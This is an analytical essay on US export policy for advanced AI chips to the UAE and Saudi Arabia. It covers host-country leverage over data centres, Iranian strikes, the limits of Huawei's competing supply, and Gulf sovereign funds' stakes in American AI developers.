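In July 2026 the United States gave up much of its leverage over the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), that moved the UAE into a group of countries made up mostly of close allies. The UAE is the only member of the group outside the multilateral export control regimes, according to the Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*. Advanced chips can now go without a licence to Emirati government agencies,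 eight American companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle, and any Emirati company that BIS approves by name, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. BIS has approved G42 and its subsidiary Core42 for 270 days, until April 2027. After that they must either qualify as "U.S. companies" or apply for a new approval.

BIS kept its licensing system, although some press reports implied that it had been abolished. According to the National Law Review, the exceptions cover only approved recipients, and everyone who will use the chips must also be approved. A company that let an unapproved Chinese customer use its chips would still break the rules. The deadline for G42 also gives Washington an occasion to ask for concessions. But to stop an approved company, an official must now take away a privilege, whereas before July 2026 leaving an application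 unanswered was enough.

American leverage therefore fell before the first phase was running, so the UAE's possession of the chips is very unlikely to have been the reason. BIS cited decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's "key role" in the current war, its trade with the United States, and Emirati direct investment there, which BIS valued at more than $1 trillion. The UAE won a concession on chips because it had something else the United States wanted, as China did with its rare earths.

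The rule matters even more for control over the technology. The agencies that no longer need a licence include the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, although the 2025 terms had reserved the campus for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. The military can now own frontier chips and decide what to train on them. This is a realistic concern because the UAE has used Chinese drones for deadly strikes in Libya and Yemen. Other export rules on dangerous uses still apply, but Washington can enforce them only if it finds out about the use.

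### What a host could do with the site

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain". A mining company can demand good terms before it invests, because the host government wants the mine. Once the company has invested, the government can raise taxes or take over the mine. A data centre full of American chips is exposed to the same risk, but the chips don't last for decades as a mine can. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that they last three to five years, and consider the threat to refuse future licences Washington's strongest tool.

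The UAE's most dramatic option is to seize the site. If G42 owns the chips, it would only have to lock out the tenant. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that nationalising and combining several companies' data centres would not be straightforward, but Stargate UAE is one cluster with one main user. OpenAI could immediately shut off its own services and remote access. The chips would keep working without Nvidia's software updates, though new bugs and security holes would go unfixed.

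A lack of spare parts would affect the site gradually. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the run about 220 times in 54 days. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would have about 1,400 such faults during the 58-day run in the example. Some faults disappear after a restart, so a host with a modest stock of spares could probably finish training one large model, but it would have much more trouble running the site for years.

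The threat of losing access to new chips would deter a government that plans to stay near the frontier for a decade. It would be less of a deterrent to a government that believes, as Dario Amodei does, that the next few years will be decisive. Such a government might value two months with 100,000 chips more than good relations with Nvidia. Seizure is therefore unlikely in ordinary times and most likely when it would do the most damage.

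Washington could also withhold arms. The UAE relies on American Patriot and THAAD missile defences, and Iran has fired on it repeatedly since the war began, so no other threat would frighten its government as much. But American troops are stationed at Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi, and weakening the country's air defences would endanger them too. The record of arms sales suggests that a supplier may not gain much from leverage it is reluctant to use.

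The UAE could instead cut off the site's electricity, or threaten to. At first, this would do little harm to the world's AI developers as a whole. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first phase of Stargate UAE would equal about 1 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The harm to OpenAI would be greater, since it would have to move users to other data centres that are already busy. The UAE would lose the rent and its reputation as a safe place to build, which it needs to fill the other 4 gigawatts. As the site grows, the threat becomes more credible, but the UAE would also give up more income by carrying it out.

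Physical access also worries security specialists because the host could use it in secret. A developer has to keep a model's weights near the chips that run it. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up about a terabyte, which someone could copy in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Encryption makes copying harder, but it is less reliable against people who can open the machines. The United States can withhold chips or arms in response only if it notices the theft, and by then it cannot recover the weights. OpenAI's best protection would be to keep its most valuable models out of the building, but that would make the site less useful to the company. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommend that data centres like this follow the National Security Agency's guidance on securing AI systems and report regularly to Washington. Such rules lower the risk, but the host's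 own staff would carry out many of them.

The UAE is more likely to ask for priority. It might want its ministries served first when chips are short, or early access to a new model. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, says the finished one-gigawatt site could connect every government agency and business in the UAE to the most advanced models. OpenAI could refuse, or withdraw a model, but it has reasons to agree. According to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026), the company has signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, state investors and energy companies, and Emirati funds own stakes in several American AI developers. A favour to such a customer would look like ordinary business, and Washington might never hear of it. This leverage is modest, but the UAE could use it more often than any other kind without risking the relationship.

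A threat to buy Chinese chips instead would be weak, since Huawei cannot yet supply its own market, but it may still influence American politicians. In October 2025 Amos Hochstein, a former American energy envoy, argued that the United States should aggressively court partners that could otherwise drift into China's sphere of influence. China is also the UAE's largest trading partner and buys much of the Gulf oil that pays for these investments, so Abu Dhabi has good reasons to stay on friendly terms with China even if it doesn't want Huawei's chips. It could help China more by quietly letting Chinese developers use American chips. If Washington found out, it could end G42's approval and stop the next shipment, and the UAE would have to take that threat seriously as long as it needs the chips.

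### The Iranian strikes and the redesign

The war with Iran showed that data centres in the UAE could be attacked by another country, a danger that had little to do with the UAE's own intentions. The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March it damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal in September. In July satellite images showed damage to two Amazon sites in Bahrain after Iran said it had hit them with missiles. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, quotes a spokesman for Iran's Revolutionary Guard calling the target "a major information-processing asset of the enemy".

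In April, Iran threatened Stargate UAE in a military video that included a map purportedly showing the site. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which Iran has targeted during the war. In October Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guard, warned that AI facilities across the region could become targets if the fighting resumed.

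In September Reuters reported, citing six people familiar with the matter, that the UAE was revising its plans. The first phase would go ahead with some extra protection, but the rest of the 5 gigawatts would probably be spread over several sites around the country. Officials were considering interceptors, electronic jamming and underground buildings, as well as halls inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the details.

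Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran wanted to make investors hesitate and failed. Construction has continued, which supports his argument, but this mostly shows what the Emirati state wants. Its foreign partners have said little in public, and one adviser to data-centre operators told Fattah and colleagues that international investors were split between going ahead and waiting. Winston Ma, a professor at New York University, warned that the Gulf could end up with "high-tech real estate with empty servers" without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies.

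A security company estimated that features such as perimeter walls and server protection add 5 to 7 per cent to the cost of a data centre, though this presumably excludes air defences. Dispersing the campus across several sites costs more, because each needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. It also makes the campus worse for training, since a large run works best when the chips are close together. Dispersal may still benefit Washington, because some American officials had reason to worry about one enormous cluster under a single Emirati company, and several smaller sites would be harder to combine.

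### Whether American chips bring American protection

A country that hosts American assets might hope they will oblige the United States to defend it. Thomas Schelling made a similar argument about soldiers in *Arms and Influence* (1966). The small American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but no president could have ignored the deaths of its soldiers in one. If data centres worked the same way, every shipment of chips would strengthen the UAE's claim on American protection, and so its leverage.

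Servers are a much weaker commitment than soldiers. A government can write off a building or compensate its owner, and an operator can move its users elsewhere. Epoch AI puts the cost of the first phase at $7.6 billion, a large loss for a company but small compared with the cost of a war. If G42 owns the chips, they are not American property. The UAE also had much stronger claims on the United States before anyone planned the campus, including the American troops at Al Dhafra and its help against Iran.

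The war is a poor test of the idea, because the United States was already fighting Iran when the first data centre was hit. So far the strikes seem to have made American technology a liability for the host as well as an asset, since Iran chose these targets partly because they were American. The strikes have probably also strengthened the operators' position in the next round of talks. Before the war the UAE could offer a safe location and quick access to electricity. Now it has to pay for hardened buildings and persuade companies to stay. OpenAI has pulled back from other Stargate projects abroad and could decide that 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi is enough.

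The claim would become stronger if American developers relied on more computing power in the UAE than they could quickly replace. At its full gigawatt, Stargate UAE would equal about 9 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but a much smaller share of what will exist in 2028. If OpenAI were then serving a large share of its users from Abu Dhabi, the UAE would know that an American president had a reason to defend the site that did not exist in 2026.

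## Saudi Arabia and the Chinese alternative

Like the UAE, Saudi Arabia plans to use cheap energy and state money to fill data centres with American chips and rent out much of the computing power. It cannot make advanced chips itself, so it would have to buy from China or do without if Washington refused to sell. American officials defended the Gulf deals of May 2025 partly by saying that China would otherwise supply the region. But Huawei's known offers abroad have been for two or three thousand chips at a time, far too few to replace what Saudi Arabia has ordered from America. A buyer can still gain from threatening to switch suppliers even if it could not switch completely, and Huawei may have more chips to sell by the end of the decade.

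### Humain's plans and progress

The kingdom's main AI company is Humain, which is majority-owned by the Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has chaired it since its launch in May 2025. On 1 November 2026 the state-controlled oil company Saudi Aramco took a 49 per cent stake, leaving the fund with 51 per cent, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

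Humain's first large chip agreements date from President Trump's visit to Riyadh that May. Nvidia planned to supply hundreds of thousands of chips over five years, starting with 18,000, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). AMD announced a $10 billion project, according to Chow's *Trump is Rewriting How the U.S. Treats AI Chip Exports*. In November 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to develop a data centre of more than 500 megawatts with Humain. Humain also buys from Qualcomm. It can make these suppliers compete on price, but it cannot avoid US export controls by switching between them, because all the chip designers are American.

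Humain is aiming for 1.7 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, 3 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. It has much less running so far. By September 2026 it had opened a cloud service on Nvidia's B300 chips and a cluster of AMD chips, and Adobe was preparing to move some work onto its Qualcomm hardware, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. In October it expanded its Nvidia order to about 27,000 chips. If the companies reach final agreements, about 6,000 B300s should start to arrive by the end of the year, and 21,000 of the newer Rubin chips from mid-2027. Together they would draw 84 megawatts, or 5 per cent of the 2027 target.

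Other projects will add to that slowly. A campus at Neom, on the Red Sea coast, has 100 megawatts under construction, and its first part should open in the last quarter of 2027, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. A state infrastructure fund has agreed to finance grid connections for up to a gigawatt of data centres, but only enough chips to use about 25 megawatts.

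Humain also needs tenants to justify the spending, as EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) points out. An unnamed American client is due to use 50 of the 84 megawatts. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement for half the capacity under construction at Neom. A Houthi attack that killed at least 13 people at Riyadh's airport on 10 October has given tenants a new reason to hesitate.

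### The November 2025 authorisation

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised chip exports to Humain and to G42 of the UAE. The announcement is usually read as allowing each company to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, which have about as much computing power as 88,000 H100s. That is less than a quarter of the 400,000 chips that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy set as the threshold for frontier-scale data centres. They considered tens of thousands of chips a manageable risk, though enough for nuclear weapons modelling and sophisticated intelligence analysis.

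The approval depended on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements". In January 2026 the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged the department to publish these requirements and set a timetable between approval and delivery. Its commercial concern was that a company cannot plan a gigawatt of data centres without knowing the rules, and that chips lose much of their value while paperwork delays their delivery.

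The secrecy also makes it hard to judge how much control Washington kept. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had suggested terms for such deals, including a ban on passing chips to others without American permission, limits on Chinese customers who train advanced models remotely, and the removal of equipment made by blacklisted companies such as Huawei. Humain may have accepted all of these terms or none. The November 2026 rule on renting to Chinese companies now partly makes up for any missing terms, since it applies to data centres everywhere.

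Washington has kept more leverage over Humain than over G42. The July 2026 rule that let approved Emirati companies buy chips without a licence did not cover Saudi companies, so Humain still needs permission for each large expansion. At the Middle East Institute's rate of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, the 2030 target would take about 1.5 million chips, more than 40 times the number the department authorised for Humain in 2025.

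### Huawei's offers abroad

In May 2025 the US government warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology it had no right to use. A week later a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would deploy 3,000 of the chips. Her office withdrew the statement the next day.

The following month Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025 and that most or all would stay in China. Later estimates put the total at about 800,000, but he seems to have been right about exports. Huawei approached buyers in the Gulf and South-East Asia that year with a couple of thousand of its second-best chips, because it could not make enough of the best ones. Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres,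 US counters*, reports that none of these approaches had led to a completed sale by August 2026.

Huawei kept trying to expand the use of its AI chips abroad in 2026. In June its cloud chief for Latin America said the company was considering deploying Ascend chips there, according to Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026). In August it bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government within 12 months. It offered 1,408 chips from its newest series, the Ascend 950, for training models, and another 600 chips, from either that series or an older one, for running them.

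In September, Malaysia's government was again considering Huawei and was leaning towards its Ascend 910C chip for a $494 million national AI project, according to *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. That choice would make Malaysia the first foreign government known to pick Chinese AI chips over American ones, but it had not decided how many to buy.

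Ten days after that report, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company could not meet demand in China, so it had no plan to expand abroad "in a fully-fledged way". According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, he added that Huawei supplied limited volumes to some countries with particularly strong demand, but he did not name them. If he meant Ascend chips, Huawei has already exported a few, though nobody else has confirmed this.

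Xu's account of domestic demand is believable. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950s in Inner Mongolia, about 80 times as many chips as Huawei offered Egypt. Huawei also raised the chip's price by 60 per cent, which a company with spare stock would be unlikely to do.

### Whether China could have filled the orders

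Counting all the chips in Ascend 950 equivalents makes it easier to compare these offers with Humain's orders. In 8-bit calculations, a B300 or GB300 is about five times as fast as an Ascend 950, and a Rubin chip is about 17.5 times as fast.

| Offer or order | Chips | Equivalent in Ascend 950s |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's bid for Egypt, 2026 | 2,008 | 2,000 at most |
| Humain's B300s due from late 2026 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
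| American authorisation for Humain, 2025 | 35,000 | 175,000 |
| Humain's full order of October 2026 | 27,000 | 400,000 |

Even the 6,000 B300s have 15 times the computing power of the Egyptian bid. So the claim that China would have filled the gap was wrong for 2025 and 2026, if it meant that Huawei would have supplied a similar amount.

Huawei could have come closer if Beijing had insisted. The company is on course to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, so replacing the authorised GB300s would have taken roughly a tenth of its output, and replacing the October order about a quarter. Chinese developers would have had to give up those chips while already so short that they were smuggling and renting Nvidia hardware. Beijing might accept that for a few thousand chips to gain a foothold in an important country, but it seems unlikely to do so for hundreds of thousands.

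Humain would also have struggled to find tenants for Huawei's chips. Nebius plans to install Nvidia hardware at Neom, and the American client has reserved Rubin chips. A developer whose software runs on Nvidia's platform has little reason to rewrite it to rent Huawei chips from Humain, particularly if using them might break American law. If Washington had refused, Saudi Arabia could have bought a small Chinese cluster for its own ministries, but it would probably have gone without most of the business of exporting computing power.

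Saudi Arabia could still have used AI without that business. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that many of the commercial benefits come from using cloud services elsewhere. A small cluster would also be enough for some of the surveillance and intelligence work that worries opponents of sales. Huawei's Egyptian bid included only 600 chips for running models, so China can already spare enough chips for some of this work. Refusing sales would therefore limit Saudi Arabia's ability to train large models much more than its ability to use existing ones.

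### Chinese cloud services and models

China can supply the rest of an AI system more easily than chips. Huawei opened a group of cloud data centres in Riyadh in 2023. Alibaba has offered cloud services there since 2022 through a joint venture with the Saudi telecoms company STC, and Tencent announced a $150 million investment in the kingdom in February 2025. These companies host ordinary software and data for Saudi customers, so they already have the sales staff and government contacts that a new entrant would need.

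Another approach avoids exporting chips altogether. In November 2026 a Chinese operator opened a cluster of Ascend 950s in Shantou, on China's south coast, beside a station where undersea cables come ashore. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* describes how foreign customers send their data there and get answers back. The project cost about $150 million, enough for only 7,500 chips at $20,000 each even if all the money had gone on chips. Customers must also be willing to send their data to China, which rules out using the cluster for much government work.

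Models are the strongest part of the Chinese offer, because developers such as DeepSeek publish the weights. Aramco has run DeepSeek's models in its own data centre in Dammam since 2025. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips but released the weights in formats that also work with Nvidia's software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. A Saudi company can therefore run a Chinese model on American chips.

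That weakens the idea that selling chips makes a whole country's AI American. It also means the popularity of Chinese models in the Gulf is poor evidence that Gulf governments would buy Chinese chips. Free models improve Saudi Arabia's position with American AI developers, but they don't help it much if the United States refuses to sell it chips.

### Why a weak alternative can win concessions

In the earlier bargaining model, each side knew what the other would have if talks failed. In practice, Washington has to guess how many chips Huawei would deliver to Riyadh, and a buyer can use that uncertainty to get better terms.

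Suppose the deal is worth S to the seller before any concessions. A buyer with no alternative would concede up to 50 to get it, while a buyer with a workable Chinese offer would concede only 30. The seller cannot tell which buyer it faces, but puts the probability of a workable Chinese offer at p. If the seller demands 50, it gets S + 50 with probability 1 − p and otherwise loses the deal. If it demands 30, it gets S + 30 for certain. Demanding less is better when:

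p > 20/(S + 50)

With S = 40, the seller should settle for 30 once it thinks the chance of a Chinese offer is above 22 per cent. If it badly wants to keep China out, so that S = 150, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but in general, the more Washington cares about losing a country to Huawei, the less convincing the threat has to be. A buyer with no alternative gets the same discount as a buyer with a real one if the seller finds the threat convincing enough.

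The model assumes that a seller who asks for too much loses the deal for good. A seller who could return with a better offer would have more reason to test the buyer's threat to turn to China. Washington can also partly check whether China could supply enough chips, since independent researchers estimate Huawei's output and Xu has said publicly that he has too few. It is much harder to know what Beijing would sacrifice for a prestigious sale. The Straits Times describes a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese AI technology, and the Gulf monarchies have turned to China before, when Washington would not sell them armed drones.

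In Egypt, a small Chinese offer was enough to get Washington's attention. Huawei offered the computing power of perhaps 400 top Nvidia chips, and the State Department began to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. elDiarioAR's *El frente secreto de la IA* found no public sign that the three companies had agreed to take part, or that Egypt had received a formal American offer. Egypt kept both options open, meeting a group of American data-centre developers while Xi Jinping was visiting Cairo.

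Washington responded by pressing Malaysia, objecting to its using Huawei equipment to handle secrets American officials had shared with it. Malaysian security officials planned talks in Washington, and the government considered a new tender that would let Nvidia and other American companies compete more directly, according to 최's *말레이시아, 美 경고에도 화웨이 AI 칩 채택 검토*. Malaysia may have wanted better terms from the Americans all along, but it also had a reason to avoid American suppliers, since American courts can order them to hand over data they store abroad. Neither country is known to have won a firm concession, and a buyer can lose goodwill by making such threats, as Pakistan found during the Cold War.

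Saudi Arabia may have had little need to threaten to turn to China, because American officials were already warning that it could. It is unclear how much this helped Saudi Arabia. During the same visit, the White House announced a Saudi commitment to invest $600 billion in the United States, which may have mattered more to Trump than the prospect of Saudi Arabia buying from Huawei.

### If Chinese supply grows

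Supporters of sales can reply that two years is too short a test. Nvidia's agreement with Humain runs for five years, and Humain's targets extend to 2034. Around the end of the decade, Humain will have to replace the chips it installs in 2026, and Huawei may have much more to offer by then.

Huawei plans to release a new generation of Ascend chips every year. According to its preliminary figures, the Ascend 980, due in 2029, would be 7.2 times as fast as the 950 in 8-bit calculations. That would be about 1.4 times the speed of the B300s that Humain is buying now, but well under half the speed of the Rubin chips it expects in 2027. A customer willing to accept chips three or four years behind the best could then consider Huawei. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's processors, aims to raise its advanced production to 100,000 wafers a month and then to half a million by 2030, according to Tom's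 Hardware.

Exports depend on what is left after Chinese customers have bought what they need. Bernstein forecasts that Chinese companies will supply $3 billion more AI chips in 2028 than Chinese customers want to buy. At $20,000 each, that would be 150,000 chips, close to the equivalent of Humain's 2025 authorisation. But the surplus is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers, and demand could grow faster. Huawei (2026) published an interview in which Liao Heng, the chief scientist of its chip-design arm, expected six or seven Chinese developers to train very large models over the next two years, with clusters of roughly 200,000 chips. If each built one cluster, they would need 1.2 to 1.4 million chips, nearly as many as Huawei will make in 2026. Huawei has an interest in making demand look high, but DeepSeek's plans suggest the figure is not absurd.

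Meanwhile, Huawei is courting Gulf customers. Its *Showcasing AI-Driven Grid Transformation* (2026) describes how it promoted its 8,192-chip system to the region's power companies at a conference in Oman in November 2026. One complete system would need four times as many chips as Huawei offered Egypt.

If Chinese supply grows, David Sacks's argument for selling early becomes stronger than the claim that China would have filled the gap at once. Converting a Saudi industry that has used American hardware for several years would be costly, and its foreign tenants would still want Nvidia chips. If Washington had refused to sell in 2025, Saudi Arabia might have waited a few years and then built its first large data centres with Huawei, as many countries did with their telephone networks.

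The same forecast is a reason for Washington to ask for more now. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought in 2025 that American leverage was probably greater than it would be for years to come. While Huawei has few chips to sell, Saudi Arabia gives up little by promising to keep Chinese equipment out of its data centres. By 2029 it might want a lot in return for that promise.

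## Gulf state money in American AI companies

The Gulf states can also offer money, whether or not China has chips to sell. Their state funds have bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Their governments have promised to invest in the United States while asking it for chips. A state keeps the chips it has bought if the relationship breaks down, but it cannot take back the money it has paid for shares, so its leverage over the company is greatest before it pays.

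### Who has invested, and how much

Abu Dhabi has the widest holdings, mainly through MGX, an investment company that G42 and the sovereign fund Mubadala set up in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), MGX owns stakes in all three developers, and the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund has a stake in xAI through Humain.

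| Date | Developer | Size of round | Gulf state investors | Amount disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | MGX | None |
| December 2024 | xAI | $6 billion | QIA, Oman Investment Authority | None |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | MGX | None |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | QIA | None |
| January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | Humain, MGX | $3 billion from Humain |
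| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | MGX, QIA | None |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | MGX | None |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | MGX, QIA | None |

*OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (The Energy Mag, 2026) gives the sizes of OpenAI's funding rounds, and *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) describes the Gulf stakes in xAI. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI's last round, 15 per cent of the total, and said this made it a "significant minority shareholder". But investors valued xAI at about $230 billion, so Humain's investment bought only about 1.3 per cent of the company. xAI's merger with SpaceX valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, which left Humain with about 0.25 per cent of the combined company.

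MGX has not said what it paid, but its share of OpenAI's largest round must have been small. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon committed $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. OpenAI (2026) reports raising another $3 billion from individuals. That leaves at most $9 billion from MGX, Microsoft and more than 20 other institutions. Even if MGX had supplied the full $9 billion, it would have bought about 1 per cent of OpenAI. The National (2026) reports that MGX has also taken part in large sales of existing OpenAI shares, but the sellers receive that money, not OpenAI.

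None of the Gulf funds is known to have a seat on any of the three boards, and they have little voting power, so any influence they have over these companies must come by other means. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its seven founders kept 50.1 per cent of the votes through a single special share. An independent trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* adds that strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints its board, and Musk controls SpaceX.

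### Amodei's memo

Anthropic at first refused some Gulf money, turning down Saudi investors in 2024 on national security grounds. Mubadala bought part of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX's stake in Anthropic that year, but Anthropic received nothing from that sale.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in an internal message that the company would change its policy and seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained and published the message in July 2025, and Oladimeji (2025), in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*, dates it to 20 July. Amodei thought the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest, and that without this money Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He admitted that the investments would enrich "dictators". But he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle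 to run a business on, as The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports.

Amodei wanted any Gulf stakes to be "purely financial", but he doubted that this would be enough. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) quotes a passage in which he wrote that the implicit promise of money in future rounds could give investors "some soft power", making their other requests harder to resist. He worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without agreeing to some of those requests. He also described a race to the bottom in which companies gained an advantage by getting closer to the Gulf governments. Since the industry had not agreed to hold back, he thought that holding back alone would only put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

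This sounds like the argument for selling chips to China that Amodei rejects, in which a company may as well sell because its rivals will. He answered in the memo that handing over the AI supply chain is more dangerous than taking money, and he still opposed large training clusters in the region. The distinction is reasonable, because owning shares in an AI company doesn't give an investor the means to train a model. But it addresses control over the technology, whereas his worry about soft power concerned bargaining leverage.

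Six weeks later QIA joined the $13 billion round, and Anthropic named it as one of about 20 significant investors. bne IntelliNews' *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (2025) reports that the size of its stake was not made public. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) named MGX as a co-leader of its next round, in which QIA also invested. In the May round, Anthropic (2026) listed MGX only as a significant investor and did not name QIA, though Zawya reports that QIA invested again. Anthropic therefore took Gulf money in three consecutive rounds, but other investors led the last one.

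### Influence without votes

Amodei's own concern was the expectation of further rounds. A developer that expects to need more money in a year has a reason to keep its investors happy now, even if nobody has asked it for anything. What this is worth to an investor depends on how hard its money would be to replace. Anthropic's May round valued it at $900 billion before the new money came in. Suppose that without the Gulf funds it could still have raised $65 billion, but only at a valuation 2 per cent lower. The existing shareholders' combined share after the round would have been:

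- with the Gulf funds: 900/965 = 93.26 per cent
- without them: 882/947 = 93.14 per cent

The difference is worth about $1.2 billion. The 2 per cent is hypothetical, but it shows how an investor with a tiny stake could matter. Losing $1.2 billion would hardly threaten a company of that size, but it is a lot to risk over, say, one critical essay about the UAE.

The Gulf funds invested again in later rounds, so companies had good reason to expect more money from them. We don't know whether that expectation led any company to make concessions. Amodei's memo is the best evidence that a chief executive felt the pressure, but he was describing a risk, and there is no public record of Anthropic making concessions.

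There is more evidence about data-centre sites. MGX invested in OpenAI in 2024 and helped to fund its Stargate project in January 2025. Four months later OpenAI agreed to use the Abu Dhabi cluster that G42 was to build. xAI agreed to develop a data centre with Humain in November 2025 and shortly afterwards took $3 billion from Humain, which said the investment built on that partnership. In both cases money and location were clearly part of one relationship, but the Gulf's electricity would have attracted the companies anyway. Gulf money also does not always lead to a Gulf data centre. In May 2026 Anthropic announced new computing agreements with Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX, but none with a Gulf company.

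Reluctance to criticise is the hardest kind of influence to detect, because outsiders cannot see what executives decide not to say. Amodei published his essay warning against very large data centres in countries with weak legal protections about four months after QIA's first investment and only weeks before MGX co-led a round. Gulf investment evidently did not stop him from raising the subject, though he gave far more attention to China, which is not an investor. OpenAI and xAI had less criticism to withhold, since neither had campaigned against building in the Gulf.

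### What foreign investment review covers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies led by the Treasury, can review any deal that would give a foreigner control of an American business. Since a law of 2018 it can also review smaller stakes in companies that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can do so if the investor gets any of the following:

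- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone
- a role in decisions about the technology or data, beyond voting its shares

CFIUS can impose conditions on a deal or recommend that the president block it. Most filings are voluntary, but an investor that is at least 49 per cent owned by a foreign government must file if it is buying 25 per cent or more of the votes in one of these sensitive companies. At Anthropic's May valuation, a quarter of the company would have cost about $240 billion. That is more than twice MGX's target for its total assets, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) puts at just over $100 billion. A separate filing requirement applies to smaller stakes in companies whose technology needs an export licence, but again only if the stake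 gives the investor control or one of the listed rights.

A small stake with none of those rights is not subject to CFIUS review. The Trump administration's February 2025 investment policy welcomed passive foreign investment and promised faster reviews for investors from allied and partner countries. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has reviewed any of the Gulf stakes.

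The rules are well suited to stopping a shareholder from taking a company's secrets or steering its research. They do much less to constrain an investor that is also the company's landlord and customer, as the UAE is for OpenAI. CFIUS has no power over a lease in Abu Dhabi, and export controls apply to the chips there but don't cover the UAE's shares in OpenAI.

### Money and the American government

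Gulf investment has probably had more effect in Washington than inside the AI companies. American officials cited it in defending both the chip agreement of 2025 and the looser licensing rules of 2026. MGX has also invested where the administration wanted a buyer, as one of the owners of the joint venture that kept TikTok operating in the United States.

Some Emirati money has gone to a business connected to President Trump. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had signed a deal to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million, four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. According to the newspaper, $187 million of the first payment went to Trump family companies. MGX also used World Liberty's digital dollar to pay for a $2 billion stake in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange.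 World Liberty can earn interest on the money backing that currency. It announced the arrangement two weeks before the chip agreement of May 2025.

World Liberty said selling the stake had nothing to do with chip policy. Trump said he did not know about the sale and that his sons handled the business. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. The New York Times investigated the Binance payment and the chip agreement in 2025 and found no evidence that either was explicitly offered in return for the other.

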